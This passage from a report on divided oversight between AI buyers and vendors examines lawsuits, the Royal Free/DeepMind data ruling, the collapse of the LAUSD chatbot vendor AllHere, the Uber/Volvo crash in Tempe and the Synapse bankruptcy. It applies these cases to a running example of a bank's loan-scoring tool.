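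Mobley could also point to more than 100 rejections from a range of employers that all used Workday, whereas a single rejection by one employer would have been very weak evidence. It therefore makes more sense to sue the vendor when the same fault may affect many buyers' customers, and the buyer when the problem is how one company used the tool, as with Rite Aid's failure to count false alerts.

None of the four cases named an upstream supplier as a defendant. The discrimination cases offer the fisherman limited help because seasonal income is not a protected characteristic. He might do better if an authority challenged the bank's failure to test or the startup's sales claims. In America, a bank's own regulators rather than the FTC would handle an unfairness case against the bank.

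### Why these cases are not a sample of all failures

Public disputes are a poor guide to how often purchased AI fails or who is usually at fault. Lawyers prefer cases with many victims, a defendant that can pay and a law that clearly applies. This favours discrimination claims against large companies, and Pieces is the only small vendor among the four main targets. Authorities also choose cases that will warn an industry. Faults that vendors and buyers fix quietly leave no public record, and neither do private settlements.

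Victims must also suspect that software was involved. Louis knew because Metropolitan named the SafeRent score in its letter. Mobley inferred it partly from rejections that arrived in the middle of the night. The fisherman might never think to ask about a model if the bank's loan officer turned him down in person.

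## Projects in which oversight failed between partners

Court disputes show whom an injured person could sue, but seldom how the companies had divided their work before anything went wrong. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct that division. Official records and press investigations cover three projects in which oversight failed between partners, at a London hospital, in the Los Angeles schools and on a road in Tempe, Arizona. None involved a regulated firm buying a finished model from a startup. Few of the partners publicly explained why they left a task undone, so their reasons are partly inferred.

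### Patient records for testing a hospital app

In September 2015 the Royal Free, a public health trust in London, agreed to let DeepMind, Google's AI company, process about 1.6 million partial patient records. According to Inside Privacy, the records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warns staff when a patient may have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

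Streams generated its alerts with a fixed formula, not a learned model. The English health service had already adopted the formula, which compares a patient's latest level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, with earlier levels. The dispute was therefore about the data used to test the app, not about a model's mistakes.

The Royal Free hospital had supplied the patient records for clinical safety tests, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2017) explains. On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. The hospital's shortcomings included not adequately telling patients that it would use their data in the tests, according to the ICO's announcement (Wired-Gov, *Royal Free*, 2017).

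Before any data moved, the partners failed to settle whether the tests needed so many identifiable records and how patients would learn of the tests. The hospital assessed the effect on privacy only after DeepMind had received the data. Only the hospital had contact with the patients, but DeepMind probably knew better how few records the tests required. The hospital regarded the project as part of patients' direct care, for which staff can normally assume consent, so it may have thought there was nothing to explain to them. DeepMind was handling the data on the hospital's instructions and may have assumed that the hospital had met the legal requirements. DeepMind later admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data.

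The regulator held the hospital responsible because the 1998 Act put its duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The regulator imposed no fine, and A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* casts doubt on whether the case met the legal test for one, which required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The hospital signed an undertaking to change its practices, and Streams could keep using the data.

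DeepMind had Google's money, so a lack of resources cannot explain its failure, as it might a startup's. But the bank in the running example could make the same mistake while trying to test its scoring tool properly. About 400 old loans to seasonal earners would be enough for the test described earlier, so sending the startup the whole archive, with names, would expose thousands of borrowers for no benefit.

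### A school chatbot whose maker collapsed

The Los Angeles project had the same three links as the bank's supply chain. The buyer was the second-largest school district in the United States. The vendor was AllHere, a Boston startup with about 50 employees that had until then mainly sold automated text messages meant to reduce absences. The chatbot, an animated sun called Ed, ran on a Microsoft AI service that connects to ChatGPT.

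AllHere's contract with the district was worth $6.2 million over two years from July 2023, with three one-year renewal options (Peele, Márquez Rosales and Festerwald, 2026, *FBI Raid of L.A. Supe Carvalho's Home, Office*). AllHere had competed against two other bidders. Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe* reports that a senior district official later said others had been fooled too, and pointed to favourable press coverage of the company. Press coverage is a poor substitute for examining a vendor's accounts, but the accounts might also have misled the district, because prosecutors allege that AllHere's founder inflated them.

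In March 2024, the district presented Ed as a personal assistant that would answer questions about grades, attendance and school transport. The district planned to start with 100 schools, but only a few tried the chatbot, each with a sample of students and parents.

### What happened to the students' data

Chris Whiteley, a senior software director whom AllHere laid off in April 2024, told journalists that the chatbot Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, even when the question did not call for it. If a mother of ten asked about one child's timetable, the chatbot processed data about all ten. When someone typed only "Hello", it returned the student's grades and progress towards graduation. He also said that it sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad, in countries such as Japan and Sweden. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports that he supplied source code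 to support this claim.

The contract required AllHere to follow the district's security policies. The district also said that AllHere needed its written consent to store student data outside the country, and an official told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the conduct Whiteley described would breach the contract. The breach may be less clear than the official suggested, because Whiteley mainly described processing data abroad, which need not involve storing it there.

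The partners failed to check what the chatbot sent and to whom. AllHere controlled the software and could have checked at any time. The district could have typed simple questions as a few invented students and asked AllHere for the full prompts that resulted. Whiteley blamed the district for not auditing enough. The district said it had closely reviewed the platform for compliance with privacy law, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024).

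The district had a written promise from AllHere and may have treated it as evidence that the data were safe. AllHere was a consultant on a product the district would own, so it may have expected the district to say if the design broke district rules. The state education department said it did not directly oversee schools' use of AI.

Whiteley says he warned the district, its inspector general and state officials but got no reply. Keierleber (2024) reports in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* that the inspector general's staff interviewed Whiteley on 2 July 2024, the day after his allegations appeared in the press. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, promised a task force to examine what had gone wrong, but it had made no public announcements by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The allegations therefore still rest mainly on the code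 and one former employee's account.

### What happened to the service and the contract

On 14 June 2024, AllHere announced on its website that it had furloughed most of its employees. The district said it shut off the chatbot that day and would restore it only once "the human-in-the-loop aspect" was back. This suggests that AllHere's staff had been providing the human oversight and that it stopped when they were furloughed.

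The district had negotiated better ownership terms than many buyers get. It owned the chatbot, Ed, and was due 2% royalties if AllHere sold it to other school districts, but the district did not gain the engineers to run Ed by owning it. In November 2024 the district still hoped to salvage the chatbot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024), but Ed never fully launched. The district kept the web portal that AllHere had built around Ed. It had paid about $3 million and insisted that it had received the services it paid for.

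The district said student data would keep the same legal protection whatever happened to AllHere. Someone would still have to confirm that AllHere and its suppliers had deleted their logs and copies of the data, and a company that has furloughed its staff can hardly do that.

AllHere's collapse also affected the Miami-Dade school system, which had a working AllHere chatbot with more than 3,000 users when it learned by email on 18 June that the company had furloughed all its employees. The school system later barred AllHere from bidding for future contracts, according to Government Technology.

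AllHere filed for liquidation on 13 August 2024 with debts of $1.75 million (Russ, 2024, *Schools Chatbot Co. Seeks Liquidation Amid Data Concerns*). Its largest creditor was Debra Kerr, a consultant who had helped sell the chatbot to Los Angeles and claimed $630,000, according to LA School Report. One of AllHere's largest assets on paper was the Los Angeles contract, valued at $2.88 million, but the company had little prospect of earning that money because it had hardly any staff left to do the remaining work. Anyone with a claim for misused data would have faced the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant has too little money to pay damages, and would have had to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

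### The criminal case

In November 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The alleged victims in the Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) are investors, not schools or students. Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December (Lee, 2024, *Woman Charged With AI Education Firm Fraud Spending on Wedding*).

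By April 2025, the two sides were discussing a way to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*, and that September prosecutors asked for more time for the talks. The case was still open in February 2026, when the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office and a house in Florida owned by Kerr. Carvalho resigned in June 2026. The authorities had not accused him of any crime, according to PBS, which still described Smith-Griffin as charged, not convicted.

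The AllHere case differs from a bank's purchase because a school district does not answer to a banking supervisor, and this one commissioned a new product instead of buying a finished one. The founder's dishonesty, if the allegations are true, is also unusual. But many startups depend on a few customers and on investors' money, so the bank's startup could close just as suddenly even if its founder is honest.

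### Emergency braking that was inactive in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both shut off when Uber's system took over from a human driver. Volvo had made it technically possible to disable them this way.

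The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reported that both companies regarded the systems as incompatible (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

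Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movements and could not predict her path. The table compares what Uber's system did with what Volvo's would have done, according to a simulation Volvo ran after the crash.

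| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Volvo's system, in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman | No action yet |
| 2.5 | Tracks her without predicting her path | Warns the driver |
| 1.4 | Still tracks her | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back for a second | Braking |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Braking |

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. The simulated results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo assumed that its sensors would work perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also approaching at 45 mph, and Volvo's system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian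 only at speeds up to 43 mph.

The NTSB named the inattention of Uber's safety operator as the probable cause of the crash. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was looking towards a mobile phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of safety by shutting off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and less than five months earlier it had reduced the number of operators in each car to one, according to Fortune (2019).

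Neither company replaced the protection that was lost when Uber's system took control. Uber was best placed to do so, because it ran the tests and knew that its system would not brake hard in an emergency. Volvo knew what its braking system could do and could have asked what would take its place. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, so its engineers may have thought they had covered the risk. Volvo had supplied a car that protected pedestrians whenever a person drove it, and may have thought that whoever wrote the driving software was responsible for everything else. A development interface agreement is meant to expose such gaps by naming who analyses each hazard.

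After the crash, Uber resolved the incompatibility by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. Volvo's warning and braking systems could then stay on while Uber's system drove.

In Tempe, unlike in the bank's case, the established manufacturer was the supplier and the software developer was the customer, and both were large companies. The bank could still make the same mistake. For example, if its old lending rules sent every application with irregular income to a senior officer, and the bank dropped that rule because it kept contradicting the new scores, fishing families would lose a protection that the startup had never known about.

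The operator's behaviour is also a warning about loan officers. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and on the night of the crash she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB described such distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. A loan officer who has seen hundreds of sensible scores may likewise stop checking them carefully.

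### A closer case in banking

Public cases of a bank, insurer or hospital stranded by a failed AI vendor are hard to find. The closest is the April 2024 bankruptcy of Synapse, an American company that supplied software but not AI models. Synapse connected banks to apps that offered accounts to the public, and kept the records of how much of the money pooled at those banks each customer owned.

When Synapse failed, the banks could not agree on who was owed what, and many customers lost access to their savings. In February 2025 the court-appointed trustee was still developing a plan to pay for preserving Synapse's systems and data, according to a status report from her law firm, Cravath (2025). The regulated banks held the money, but each depended on Synapse's records to return it. The bank in the example would have a smaller version of this problem if the startup held the only logs showing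 why the tool had refused an applicant.

A failed AI vendor can leave its customers with even less. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, notes that a bankrupt company whose product relies on another company's model may hold only a limited licence to that model. A competitor that bought the startup's software might still need the laboratory's permission to run the scoring tool. Keeping copies of the software with a third party, a common precaution against a supplier's bankruptcy, would not solve this unless the laboratory also agreed to keep serving the model.

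### Three causes of failure

These failures have three main causes, which call for different precautions.

| Cause | Clearest example | How it could affect the bank | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the task | Replacing Volvo's braking in Tempe | Nobody replaces an old lending check when the tool goes live | A list of tasks and existing safeguards, with a name beside each |
| A party had the task but lacked access | Checking student data in Los Angeles | The bank must explain a score but cannot see the startup's logs | Test access, copies of logs or an outside tester |
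| The party with the task ceased to exist | AllHere's human oversight of Ed | Nobody can retrain or repair the tool | The bank's own records and another way to assess loans |

The second row is the least certain, because the district may have had a right to inspect the prompts and not used it. The Royal Free case fits only partly. Neither partner clearly took on the task of deciding how many records the tests needed, but the hospital had the duty and the means to inform its patients and did not do it properly.

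A precaution against one cause of failed oversight can make another worse. If the contract makes the startup responsible for monitoring the scores, it is clear who should do it, but the monitoring ends if the startup closes. The bank can reduce that risk by having its own staff monitor the scores at least once a year, using the bank's own copies of the scores and repayment data.
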